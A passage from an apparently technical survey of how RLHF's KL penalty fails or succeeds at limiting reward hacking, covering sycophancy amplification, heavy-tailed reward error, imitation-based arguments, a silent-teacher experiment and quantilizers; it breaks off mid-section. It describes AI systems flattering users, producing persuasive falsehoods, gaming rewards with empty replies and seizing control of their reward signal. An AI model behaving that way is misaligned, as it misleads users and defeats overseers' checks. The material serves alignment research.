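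*ODIN* (2024) shows the same trade-off in experiments on answer length. Reward models often overrate long answers, and supervised models commonly produce them, so length counts as a common exploit here. A larger KL weight prevented excessive growth in length, but it also kept the policy closer to its supervised starting point, and the policy's win score in evaluation got worse. The penalty can restrain a common exploit if β is high enough, but the policy then loses some of the improvement that RLHF was supposed to bring.

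### How the shift depends on the reference's own answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case. They measure a policy's sycophancy only on prompts where the user states or implies a false belief, as the average rate at which its answers endorse that belief. Their β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the β used here, and the formulas below replace it with 1/β.

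Tilting gives each answer a weight of exp(r/β). The average of any quantity g under the tilted policy is therefore the reference's average of g·exp(r/β), divided by Z, the reference's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the reference's own average of g leaves a covariance:

E_π*[g] − E_π₀[g] = Cov_π₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

If g equals 1 for answers that show a behaviour and 0 for all others, the left-hand side is the change in how often the policy shows that behaviour. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is overrepresented among the reference's high-scoring answers. Everything on the right-hand side concerns the reference, so a developer could estimate the direction of the change before training by sampling answers from the reference and scoring them.

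For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the covariance reduces to

q − p = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's answers that show the behaviour and m₀ is the average over the others. In the flattery example m₁ is 7.4 times m₀. Setting m₀ to 1 makes Z equal to 0.3 × 7.4 + 0.7, or 2.9, and the shift is 0.21 × 6.4 / 2.9, which is the rise of 46 points from 30% to 76%.

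The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a base rate of one half, 0.21 at 30% and about 0.01 at 1%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that when the reference policy is confident in its answer whatever the user believes, this factor is close to zero and amplification effectively disappears. That is right for moderate reward advantages, but a large enough advantage can still make a rare behaviour common. An advantage of 10β raises a behaviour's rate from 1% to 99.6%, though this requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats.

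Under weak optimization, where β is large compared with the differences in reward, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies again:

q − p ≈ p(1 − p) · (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers) / β

Only the gap between the two averages matters here. Across many prompts, sycophancy rises if the average gap is positive when each prompt is weighted by its p(1 − p). Prompts on which the reference often gives both kinds of answer therefore count for much more than prompts on which it nearly always gives the same kind.

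Under stronger optimization, the outcome depends on the highest scores in each group, so a behavior that declines under weaker optimization can increase. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a case in which one group of answers always scores 1, while the other nearly always scores 0 but occasionally scores much higher. If flattery is the second group, with a base rate of 50% and a score of 5 for one flattering answer in a hundred, it falls to 40% at β = 2 but rises to 97% at β = 0.5. A developer who had tested only β = 2 would have expected flattery to decline. But the policy at β = 0.5 has a KL of about 5 nats, so a cap of 1 nat would have ruled it out. Although flattery as a whole is common in this example, nearly all of the flattery at β = 0.5 comes from the high-scoring answers, which are rare in the base policy.

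### How rater bias enters the reward

Reward models usually learn from comparisons by the Bradley-Terry rule, under which the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. If raters choose the first answer 60% of the time, its score should be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward gap between answers that agree with the user's false belief and answers that correct it can come only from mixed pairs, which contain one of each. They define the raters' bias on a prompt as the average, over mixed pairs, of the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. This bias equals the mean reward gap if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry rule and the comparison data are unlimited.

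Dividing by β then magnifies the bias. Suppose all flattering answers have one score and all critical answers another, and raters prefer flattery 60% of the time. At β = 0.2, tilting multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5⁵, or 7.6, which raises the share of flattering answers from 30% to 76%. Some developers use a much smaller β. Lambert's RLHF Book lecture mentions a fixed value of 0.05 in open-instruct, an open-source codebase for training language models. If raw Bradley-Terry scores entered the objective at that value, the exact solution would reach 76% even if raters preferred flattery in only 52.5% of mixed pairs. These figures show how sensitive the optimum is to rater bias, but they don't predict the result of training, because pipelines often rescale rewards and stop well short of the exact solution.

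Raters can also choose flattery more often than not and still produce a reward model that scores it lower on average, because a few lopsided losses outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten flattering answers are subtle and win 60% of their comparisons with critical answers, while the tenth is blatant and wins 1%. Raters then choose flattery 54% of the time, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so very gentle training reduces flattery slightly. At β = 1, however, total flattery increases, because subtle flattery rises from 27% to 37% of answers while blatant flattery falls from 3% to 0.03%. The KL for this shift is only 0.05 nats.

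Real choices need not fit the Bradley-Terry rule, and Shapira and colleagues construct a four-answer example in which the bias is 0.32 but the mean reward gap is −0.07. They also show that the gap can be at most 0.33 smaller than the bias if every preference probability lies between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by 3 percentage points on average. Under those conditions, the gap is guaranteed to be positive only when raters prefer agreement more than about 58% of the time.

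The bias might come from raters who find a supportive answer kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief, or from raters who share the user's misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the second cause makes the bias worst when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) found evidence of some bias in existing preference data, where raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. In a non-negligible fraction of cases, both people and reward models preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

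### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, mostly from the benchmarks TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and hesitantly guessing that it does. In others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

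For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers with the same model, 64 under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to put factual accuracy first. They scored the answers with three reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

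On the remaining 60 to 70% of prompts, the reward models favoured correction, so these results do not show a general preference for agreement. Some of the measured gap may also reflect style. The instruction to support the user probably produced warmer and more assertive answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or the intensity of sentiment. They also fixed an even split between agreeing and correcting answers, so the experiment measures how the reward differs between the two groups but not how often a reference policy would agree without being told to.

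In a second experiment, Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction about direction. Using answers from one model, they sorted the prompts by whether the reward gap favoured agreement or correction. They then ran best-of-n on a different model, a supervised version of LLaMA 3. As n grew, the highest-scoring answer was sycophantic more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This is a fair test, since the model under selection did not write the answers used to sort the prompts. But best-of-n selects with the same reward model that defined the groups, so the test is better evidence of how well the gap transfers between models than of how reinforcement learning behaves.

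To test the effect of reinforcement learning, they compared the supervised LLaMA 3 model with a version trained further by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. The PPO model was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. The comparison covers only one pair of models and does not measure how much KL divergence the increase required.

Base rates could explain why sycophancy can rise overall when the reward favours agreement on only a minority of prompts. Suppose the reward favours agreement by 2β on 35% of prompts, where the reference agrees with the user 30% of the time, and favours correction by 2β on the rest, where the reference agrees 10% of the time. Tilting raises agreement to 76% in the first group and lowers it to 1.5% in the second. Average sycophancy rises from 17% to 28%, because on most prompts there was little sycophancy to remove.

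### Where the argument stops

The argument depends on the base rate. If the reference policy agrees with a false belief 1% of the time instead of 30%, an advantage of 2β raises that rate to 7% instead of 76%. Starting from 0.1%, the rate reaches only 0.7%. A developer who trained the supervised model on demonstrations that correct users' mistakes could therefore make the KL penalty much more useful against sycophancy without changing β. The two views agree on this, but disagree on a factual question about the reference policies that developers use.

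Truthful correction also requires little KL divergence when the reference model already corrects often. In the business plan example, if the reward model had scored criticism 2β higher than praise, tilting would have cut flattery from 30% to 5.5%, with a KL of 0.19 nats. That is less than half the KL needed to raise flattery to 76%. Either change is possible under the penalty, and which one happens depends on the reward. When the true answer is rare, though, the penalty works against it. If the reference model corrects a popular misconception in only 1% of its answers, and raters reward the correction by an extra 2β, 93% of the trained model's answers will still fail to correct it.

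An exploit can also spread without earning more reward than correct answers. Suppose the reference's answers to a hard question are 30% correct, 30% convincing but false, and 40% visibly bad, and raters can't distinguish the first two kinds. As β approaches zero, training removes the visibly bad answers, and the correct answers and convincing falsehoods each rise to 50%, because tilting never changes the odds between answers with equal scores. The KL divergence from the reference approaches only 0.51 nats.

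All of these results assume that training reaches the exact solution. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested how far ordinary training departs from it. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, each with 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. In place of human raters, they used a program that accepted the correct product and one designated wrong answer per problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. In the starting model, wrong answers held 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers, averaged over problems. The exact solution would keep this share at 12.8% for every β.

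Without a KL penalty, the trained model's share of accepted wrong answers fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share averaged 16%, but individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates its updates from sampled answers, the share rose by about 66 percentage points when all 64 problems accepted the same answer. The difference arises because all the problems use the same parameters. An update that makes an answer more likely on one problem tends to make it more likely on others, and problems that reject the answer push it back down. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the share no longer depended on whether problems accepted the same wrong answer.

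Agreeing with the user could earn reward on many unrelated prompts, so by analogy ordinary training might amplify this habit more than the exact solution does. In Shapira and colleagues' figures, however, the reward favours agreement on a minority of prompts, and training on the prompts where it favours correction would weaken the habit. Li and colleagues also caution that a shared error in their set-up is the same two-digit string each time, whereas in a language model it would be a shared kind of mistake.

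The other idealization, unlimited comparison data, matters less to the measured tilt because the public reward models learned from finite data. The figure of 30 to 40% therefore already includes any resulting errors. The experiment cannot separate those errors from bias among the raters, and a developer would want to know how much each contributes before paying for better comparisons.

Li and colleagues also added the KL penalty back. Where each wrong answer was acceptable on only one problem, raising β to 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because training without the penalty had been suppressing those answers. The penalty pulls a model back towards the reference model's mixture of right and wrong answers, so it helps only if training without it would make that mixture worse.

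## The view that rare exploits also fit within a small KL budget

Despite the argument from flattery, the budget view can still hold that a KL penalty should hold back behaviour that the reference policy hardly ever shows. Two lines of work give reasons to doubt even this. The first is that if a reward model very occasionally makes an enormous error, a policy can gain a lot of reward by exploiting it so rarely that the KL barely increases. The second is that a reference policy trained to imitate people can't make simple behaviour improbable enough for the penalty to hold it back, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way.

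### Enormous rewards at tiny probabilities

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, is named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Its argument depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare among the reference policy's answers. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if Pr(score > x) shrinks more slowly than every exponential as x increases, so that e^(tx) · Pr(score > x) grows without limit for every t above zero. Distributions with power-law tails are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

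Suppose the reward of the reference policy's answers exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1, so its mean is 2. One in a hundred million of these answers scores above 10,000, and those answers average 20,000. If the trained policy gives such answers 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference, its average reward rises from 2 to about 22. The high-scoring answers have become 100,000 times as probable, a log-ratio of 11.5, but they make up only a thousandth of the output, so they contribute 0.0115 nats. The other answers have become slightly rarer, which subtracts 0.001, so the total KL is about 0.01 nats.

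A higher threshold makes the same gain cheaper. Answers that score above a million average two million, so the policy needs only one in 100,000 of them to add 20 to the mean, and the KL falls to 0.00015 nats. In general, adding c to the mean takes a share of roughly c/t above a threshold t, and the KL is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1/Pr(score > t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so this quantity goes to zero as t rises. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the quantity does not go to zero. For example, raising the mean of an exponential distribution from 1 to 21 requires a KL divergence of at least 17 nats.

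Kwa and his co-authors prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily large mean and an arbitrarily small KL from the original. They extend this result to language models. A language model can in principle produce any distribution over complete responses one token at a time, so a policy can multiply the original model's probability of each response by a factor that depends only on the response's score. The KL between the policy and the original model then equals the KL between their score distributions.

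A heavy-tailed reward makes the normalizing constant Z infinite at every β, so exponential tilting has no solution here, and raising β can't fix that.

If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with a KL near zero can't be much better than the reference, however high its reward. Kwa and co-authors call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" suggests more damage than the theorem proves, since 99.9% of the answers in the example come from the reference. The theorem doesn't quantify the harm from the other 0.1%, which depends on what those answers are.

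The budget view's arithmetic is also still correct. By the formula for d(q, p), 0.01 nats is enough to raise a behaviour's probability from one in a hundred million to 0.1%, whatever the reward distribution. Heavy tails change the incentive. If the reward is normally distributed, a policy gains more by making its ordinary good answers a little more common than by producing one absurd answer in a thousand, but with a heavy-tailed reward the absurd answer is worth more than all the ordinary improvement.

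Training may not find such a policy. Kwa and his co-authors note that under a fixed penalty, low-KL policies are only one of many kinds that earn high reward. They think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow, so quality could grow too. They are more worried about a cap on KL. Their toy model lets a policy adjust the quality of its answers, how often it cheats and how extreme the cheating is. Making the cheating more extreme adds very little KL, and once reward is large, the policy can give up quality to make room for it with little loss. They expect, but do not prove, that quality would end up near the reference policy's level.

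### Light tails and independent errors

The same paper proves a theorem in the opposite direction. Write the reward as r = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error, and suppose that the two are independent. Then

exp(r/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

and tilting reweights quality exactly as it would if the reward had no error at all. If quality is normal with standard deviation σ, its mean rises by σ²/β. The error uses up some of the KL: when quality and error have the same spread, the policy gets 71% of the improvement that the same KL would have brought with a perfect reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* concludes that quality grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided quality itself has no ceiling. The factorization is safe at every β when both tails are thinner than any exponential, as normal tails are.

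A simulation in the paper shows both cases. Kwa and his co-authors drew quality and error separately, gave quality twice the spread of the error, and applied best-of-n with n up to 65,536. With normal errors, quality rose steadily. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, in five cases out of six it peaked between 100 and 1,000 draws, where best-of-n has a KL of 3.6 to 5.9 nats, and then declined. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never improved quality noticeably.

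Independence between error and quality is the less plausible of the two assumptions. Kwa and his co-authors say that real reward models seem to violate it, and they give an example in which a little dependence is enough to stop quality from rising. Quality in the example is normal with standard deviation 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but it has standard deviation 2 for mediocre answers and is always zero for very good and very bad ones. Nearly all the extreme scores therefore belong to mediocre answers with large positive errors. The paper gives the limiting quality as zero, but working through the integral gives one standard deviation above average. Either way, quality stops rising however hard the policy optimizes, even though no heavy tail is involved.

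El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They showed that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that error is independent of the goal. They model optimization as keeping only cases whose score exceeds a rising threshold. If quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than the error, the quality of the remaining cases keeps rising with the threshold, whatever the correlation between quality and error. However, the score becomes a poor guide to which of the top cases is best.

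In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors fall on the worst answers, so optimization drives quality to its minimum. With one choice of their parameters, a threshold 30 times the smallest possible error leaves average quality at about a thousandth of its starting value. Within this family, a somewhat lighter tail makes quality fall faster, because a large error is then stronger evidence of a bad answer. Persuasive falsehoods could have this structure if raters most overrate the answers with the least substance. Majka and El-Mhamdi offer no evidence on reward models and call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

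### Tests on reward models

Kwa and his co-authors tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used each to score 30,000 random token sequences, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The scores looked roughly normal for the Pythia model on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavier tail. The Llama text is the better test, because the theorem concerns scores among the reference model's answers, and no developer uses random tokens as a reference.

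Sampling reveals little about events rarer than one in 16,000, so Kwa and his co-authors also searched for high-scoring text with an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found was gibberish that scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for the chat model's answers. But the chat model gave that sequence a log-probability of −1,340. A policy that inserted it into 1% of its answers would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in average reward. A policy with the same KL could gain far more by restricting itself to the highest-scoring 1.6 in a million of the chat model's answers, as the budget view predicts. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences, though, and Kwa and his co-authors do not rule out that a better search would find a worse exploit.

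Kwa and his co-authors had to create heavy-tailed error themselves to see its effect in a real training run. They trained Pythia 1B with PPO, treating a reward model's score as the true reward. The proxy reward was that score plus a heavy-tailed error based on how many times "the" appeared. A controller adjusted the penalty towards a KL target of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later it wrote little else, and the proxy reward passed a billion. No practical KL penalty could offset a reward of that size. However, the exploit was easy to find because almost any English answer contains a few "the"s, which training could gradually increase. An exploit that appears once in a hundred million answers would give training nothing to start from. Kwa and his co-authors add that clipping the rewards would have prevented the result.

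Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails artificially. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, then trained it with GRPO against a smaller reward model, raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. With the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The ranking of answers stays the same, so the preferences between them don't change. Under a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept climbing, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The distances between scores therefore matter as well as their order, but comparing two answers determines only the order.

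A second experiment used the reward model's own weaknesses to produce the extreme scores. The reward model received the policy's output as raw token numbers, without the prompt, and training searched for sequences that scored abnormally high. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew fatter than a normal distribution's, and an independent reward model's score rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. This is the closest either paper comes to a naturally occurring heavy tail, but the set-up removes much of what would restrain an exploit in RLHF. Successful attacks of this type can consist of nonsense text, which a person reading the answers would reject at once.

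Zhang and colleagues also analyse best-of-n and find that its reward stays under control for a broad class of heavy tails, because it must sample an extreme answer before it can choose one. This limits the proxy reward but doesn't guarantee better answers. In the simulation by Kwa and his co-authors, best-of-n lost its early gains in quality when the errors were heavy-tailed.

### Can human approval have a heavy tail?

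No reward over a finite set of responses can be strictly heavy-tailed, because it has a largest value. Kwa and his co-authors acknowledge this and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed curve up to them. Human ratings don't reach large values. On a scale from 1 to 7, the earlier inequality limits the gain in average rating to 6·√(K/2) for a KL of K nats. A policy within 0.01 nats of the reference can raise its average rating by at most about 0.42 points, whatever its responses.

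Comparisons between two answers have no maximum score, but they similarly limit how large a lead raters can express. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that raters prefer the higher-scored one. A lead of 10,000 would mean that raters choose the other answer once in about 10⁴³⁴³ comparisons. Raters who pick the wrong button 1% of the time can't express a lead of more than 4.6. An extreme score in RLHF must therefore come from the reward model, whose output has no built-in ceiling and which has to extrapolate to answers unlike any that raters compared.

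So the heavy-tail argument is a bigger problem for how well the reward model matches the raters than for the raters' own judgments. A developer can reduce the problem by clipping scores or passing them through a bounded function, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* itself says that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents it. But clipping does harm where the true stakes have heavy tails. An agent that trades shares earns heavy-tailed profits, and with clipped rewards it would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. For chat answers that people rate, clipping seems to lose little. Persuasive falsehoods can be rewarded without extreme scores in any case, because they only have to earn as much approval as the truth, or slightly more.

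### Why an imitator cannot rule out simple behaviour

Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about the tail of the reward. They look at how the reference policy learned its behavior. A developer wants the trained model to stay close to the behavior of trustworthy people, but can only keep it close to a model that imitates them.

A policy can be close to the imitator and still be far from the people it imitates. Training on human text makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, so the imitator gives a reasonable probability to whatever people do. The penalty limits KL(trained policy ‖ imitator). Neither limits KL(trained policy ‖ people). Suppose the imitator matches people except that it gives a probability of one in a thousand to something they never do. KL(people ‖ imitator) is then only 0.001 nats. Yet a policy within 1 nat of the imitator can do that thing 22%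 of the time, which makes KL(trained policy ‖ people) infinite.

An imitator leaves some probability on things people would never do because finite data can't exclude them, especially in situations the data doesn't cover. Cohen and colleagues make this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. Each program gets a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and Bayes' rule updates the weights. Their theorem applies to any event that has never happened before and that a short program can describe. Once the event occurs, some policy earns nearly the maximum possible reward while its KL from the imitator, summed over all remaining steps, stays below a fixed amount. That amount depends on the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward function and a target level of reward,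 plus a small constant.

The proof pairs each program with a twin that behaves identically until the unprecedented event, then does whatever earns the most reward. Since the event has never happened, the twin has predicted all the data just as well as the original, and it has less weight only because it is longer. If describing the switch takes 30 extra bits, the twins hold at least about a billionth of the total weight, since 2⁻³⁰ is roughly 10⁻⁹. A policy that behaves like the twins after the event therefore has a KL of at most 30 · ln 2, or 20.8 nats, however long it continues. Once the policy has taken a few of the twins' actions, the imitator shifts weight to the twins and begins to predict the rest.

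Better demonstrations don't help, since the twin's behaviour after the event doesn't depend on how the demonstrators behaved. More demonstrations hardly help either. The amount of data isn't a term in the bound, and it matters only because events that are still unprecedented after a lot of experience take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that enormous datasets don't contain. A policy can also imitate the reference until a new situation arrives, which uses no KL and leaves the whole budget available.

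The budget view requires a reference policy that rarely misbehaves. If Cohen and colleagues are right, there is a lower bound on the probability that an open-minded imitator will show a simple behaviour in a new situation, and the negative logarithm of that bound may be only a few tens of nats. They worry most about agents that can seize control of their own reward signal. That strategy takes few words to describe, and trusted people would never demonstrate it.

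### The silent teacher

To test whether a real language model has the same weakness, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text. They set up a conversation in which Mixtral wrote a student's lines and a reinforcement learning agent wrote a teacher's. Mixtral was also the agent's reference policy. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

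They first tried a fixed penalty per token, as is usual in RLHF, but couldn't find a value that worked. Small penalties stopped mattering once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, and penalties large enough to prevent this kept it from learning anything. They switched to a hard cap of 10 or 20 nats on the KL of the whole episode, which they built into the agent's network so that the agent could not exceed it. They raised the allowance gradually during training.

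The agents learned to send empty messages. The student tends to answer an empty line from the teacher with another empty line, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Each reply earns a reward, so a transcript of blank turns collects many rewards of 0.5 in the space of a few real replies. The 20-nat agents used much of their KL budget at the start to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing it added little KL. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns, which used a further one-time amount of KL. The 10-nat budget was too small for agents to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but they used nearly all of it to move toward the same behavior.

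The language model GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the more heavily optimized teacher won.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex and unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents had drifted further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. With a KL of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference does about once in 22,000 cases. They find it implausible that in even one in 22,000 recorded lessons, a teacher repeatedly answers a remark such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Nobody counted such lessons, so this is a guess. Mixtral learned from many kinds of text, and blank turns may be more common in badly formatted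 transcripts than in classrooms.

### Episode KL and per-token KL

Cohen and colleagues also tested longer conversations by retraining the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total KL caps, which halved the KL per token. Even so, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. The switch uses up KL only once, and in a longer episode more of the text comes after it.

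The total KL over an episode is therefore the quantity to monitor. The per-token average falls as the conversation gets longer, which makes a permanent switch look like a small and shrinking drift. A fixed per-token target is also a problem, because the total KL it allows grows with length. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of about 1,400 tokens has enough KL to make a one-in-a-million behaviour certain, and one of about 2,800 tokens has enough for a one-in-a-trillion behaviour. An agent that works through a long task in one episode passes both lengths early on.

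A small enough cap on the episode KL still limits how often a policy can make a switch of this kind. If the switch takes 20.8 nats, a policy capped at 1 nat can make it in about 6% of episodes. With a cap of 12.6 nats, the most that 300,000 comparisons could support in the model by Aouad et al., it can do so in 64%. Cohen et al. likewise conclude that only a fairly tight limit on lifetime KL would prevent near-maximal reward, and they propose changing the imitator instead.

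### How far the imitation argument reaches

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and the theorem's policy needs an optimizer that can find near-optimal behaviour in any situation. Cohen and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't directly validate the theory, because both Mixtral and the agent are too weak. The agent's policy was a single trainable layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. The theorem also assumes that the best strategy is simple because it maximizes a simply described reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment does support the middle of the argument, that an optimizer can push an imitator into a simple pattern it would rarely choose and that staying there then adds little KL.

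The evidence is also thin. Cohen and colleagues did three runs with the 20-nat cap and four with the 10-nat cap, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn as much reward as the others. Their reference was a raw pretrained model, while most RLHF starts from a fine-tuned assistant. Fine-tuning on thousands of helpful answers probably makes blank replies much rarer, though even a hundredfold drop in their probability would add at most 4.6 nats to the KL needed to restore them.

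The experiment used a sentiment classifier in place of a human rater, and no person would have approved of the silent teacher. When the rater is a person, the argument is strongest for habits that are both simple and welcome, such as always telling users they are right or always reporting that the task succeeded. These habits take few words to describe, while a lie tailored to one reader's blind spots takes many more. In the theorem, even that lie needs only a small KL budget, because the twin program needs only the instruction to maximize approval and can work out the lie from there. A real reference policy contains such a twin only if it can already work out what would deceive its reader, so the assumption becomes less far-fetched as reference models improve.

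## The view that RLHF needs a different budget

Some researchers accept much of the case against the KL penalty but still want a limit on how far training can move a model. They propose measuring the movement differently, adding a rule about particular behaviours, or replacing the reference policy.

Two behaviours are enough to compare the proposals. When a user asks about a weak business plan, the reference policy praises the plan in 30% of its answers and tells an elaborate lie in one in a million. A KL cap of 1 nat lets the praise rise to 96% or the lie to 9.5%, so a good replacement should limit both more tightly.

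### Capping the probability ratio

A developer could limit how many times more probable any single answer may become. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few percent. In RLHF, a 0.1-quantilizer would rank the reference model's answers by reward and draw from the top 10%. A developer could approximate this by sampling 100 answers and choosing at random among the ten best.

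A 0.1-quantilizer makes the top-scoring tenth of the reference model's answers ten times as probable and removes the rest. A lie with a reference probability of one in a million can therefore rise to at most one in 100,000. The quantilizer has a KL of about 2.3 nats from the reference, but a KL cap of 2.3 nats would allow the lie to reach 20%. The protection doesn't reduce reward much. If the scores are normally distributed, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with at most 2.15 for any policy with the same KL.

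Best-of-n is also a ratio cap, since it can't make any answer more than n times as probable. A ratio cap also removes the problem of heavy-tailed rewards. In the earlier example, where one answer in a hundred million scores above 10,000, those answers can add only 0.002 to the average reward with a cap of 10.

The same cap does not limit the praise, because ten times 30% is more than 100%. If flattering answers score highest, every answer in the top tenth is flattering. Holding praise to 35% would require a cap of 1.17, which means discarding only the lowest-scoring 14% of answers. The average reward would then rise by 0.26 standard deviations instead of 1.75.

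Taylor's worst-case guarantee has the same gap. Suppose some answers do harm that the reward leaves out, and nobody knows which ones. A 0.1-quantilizer makes no answer more than ten times as probable, so its average harm is at most ten times the reference's, whatever the harms are. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the factor is 100. No other strategy with the same largest ratio has a better guarantee. If the one-in-a-million lie does 1,000 units of harm, the reference's average harm from it is 0.001, and the 0.1-quantilizer's is at most 0.01. If each flattering answer does 1 unit of harm, the reference's average is 0.3, and the 0.1-quantilizer's is at most 3. The second bound doesn't help the developer, because the average can't exceed 1 anyway.

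Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, says the guarantee assumes that the demonstrations are adequate in any respect the designer leaves out of the reward. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, reasons that teachers may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Flattery breaks this assumption if the reference often flatters and the raters don't mark it down.

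Carey also found that the guarantee depends on the hidden part of the reward having an upper limit. If it has only a lower limit, either plain imitation or plain optimization has a better guarantee. He then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxy rewards. In one, a hopping robot's true score measured how long it stayed up and how far it travelled, while its proxy measured how far it leaned forward. An agent trained on the proxy leaned forward and fell over.

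The quantilizers earned more true reward than the agents trained on the proxy in all three tasks. On the hopping task, a 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat agents that simply imitated the human demonstrations, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee held and the one where the theory predicted the best results. Carey points out that his quantilizers only approximated the ideal, because they learned from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations.

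A ratio cap is even weaker over a whole conversation. If each reply has a cap of 10, a pattern that runs through ten replies can become ten billion times as probable. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the method to decisions with many steps. A developer could also cap the ratio for the whole conversation, which would restore the limit on the lie but not on the praise.

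### Chi-squared divergence over the states visited

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy reward is acceptable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. A policy trained on it blocks the on-ramps, so the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps never move.

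They then prove a lower limit on the true improvement, using the chi-squared divergence:

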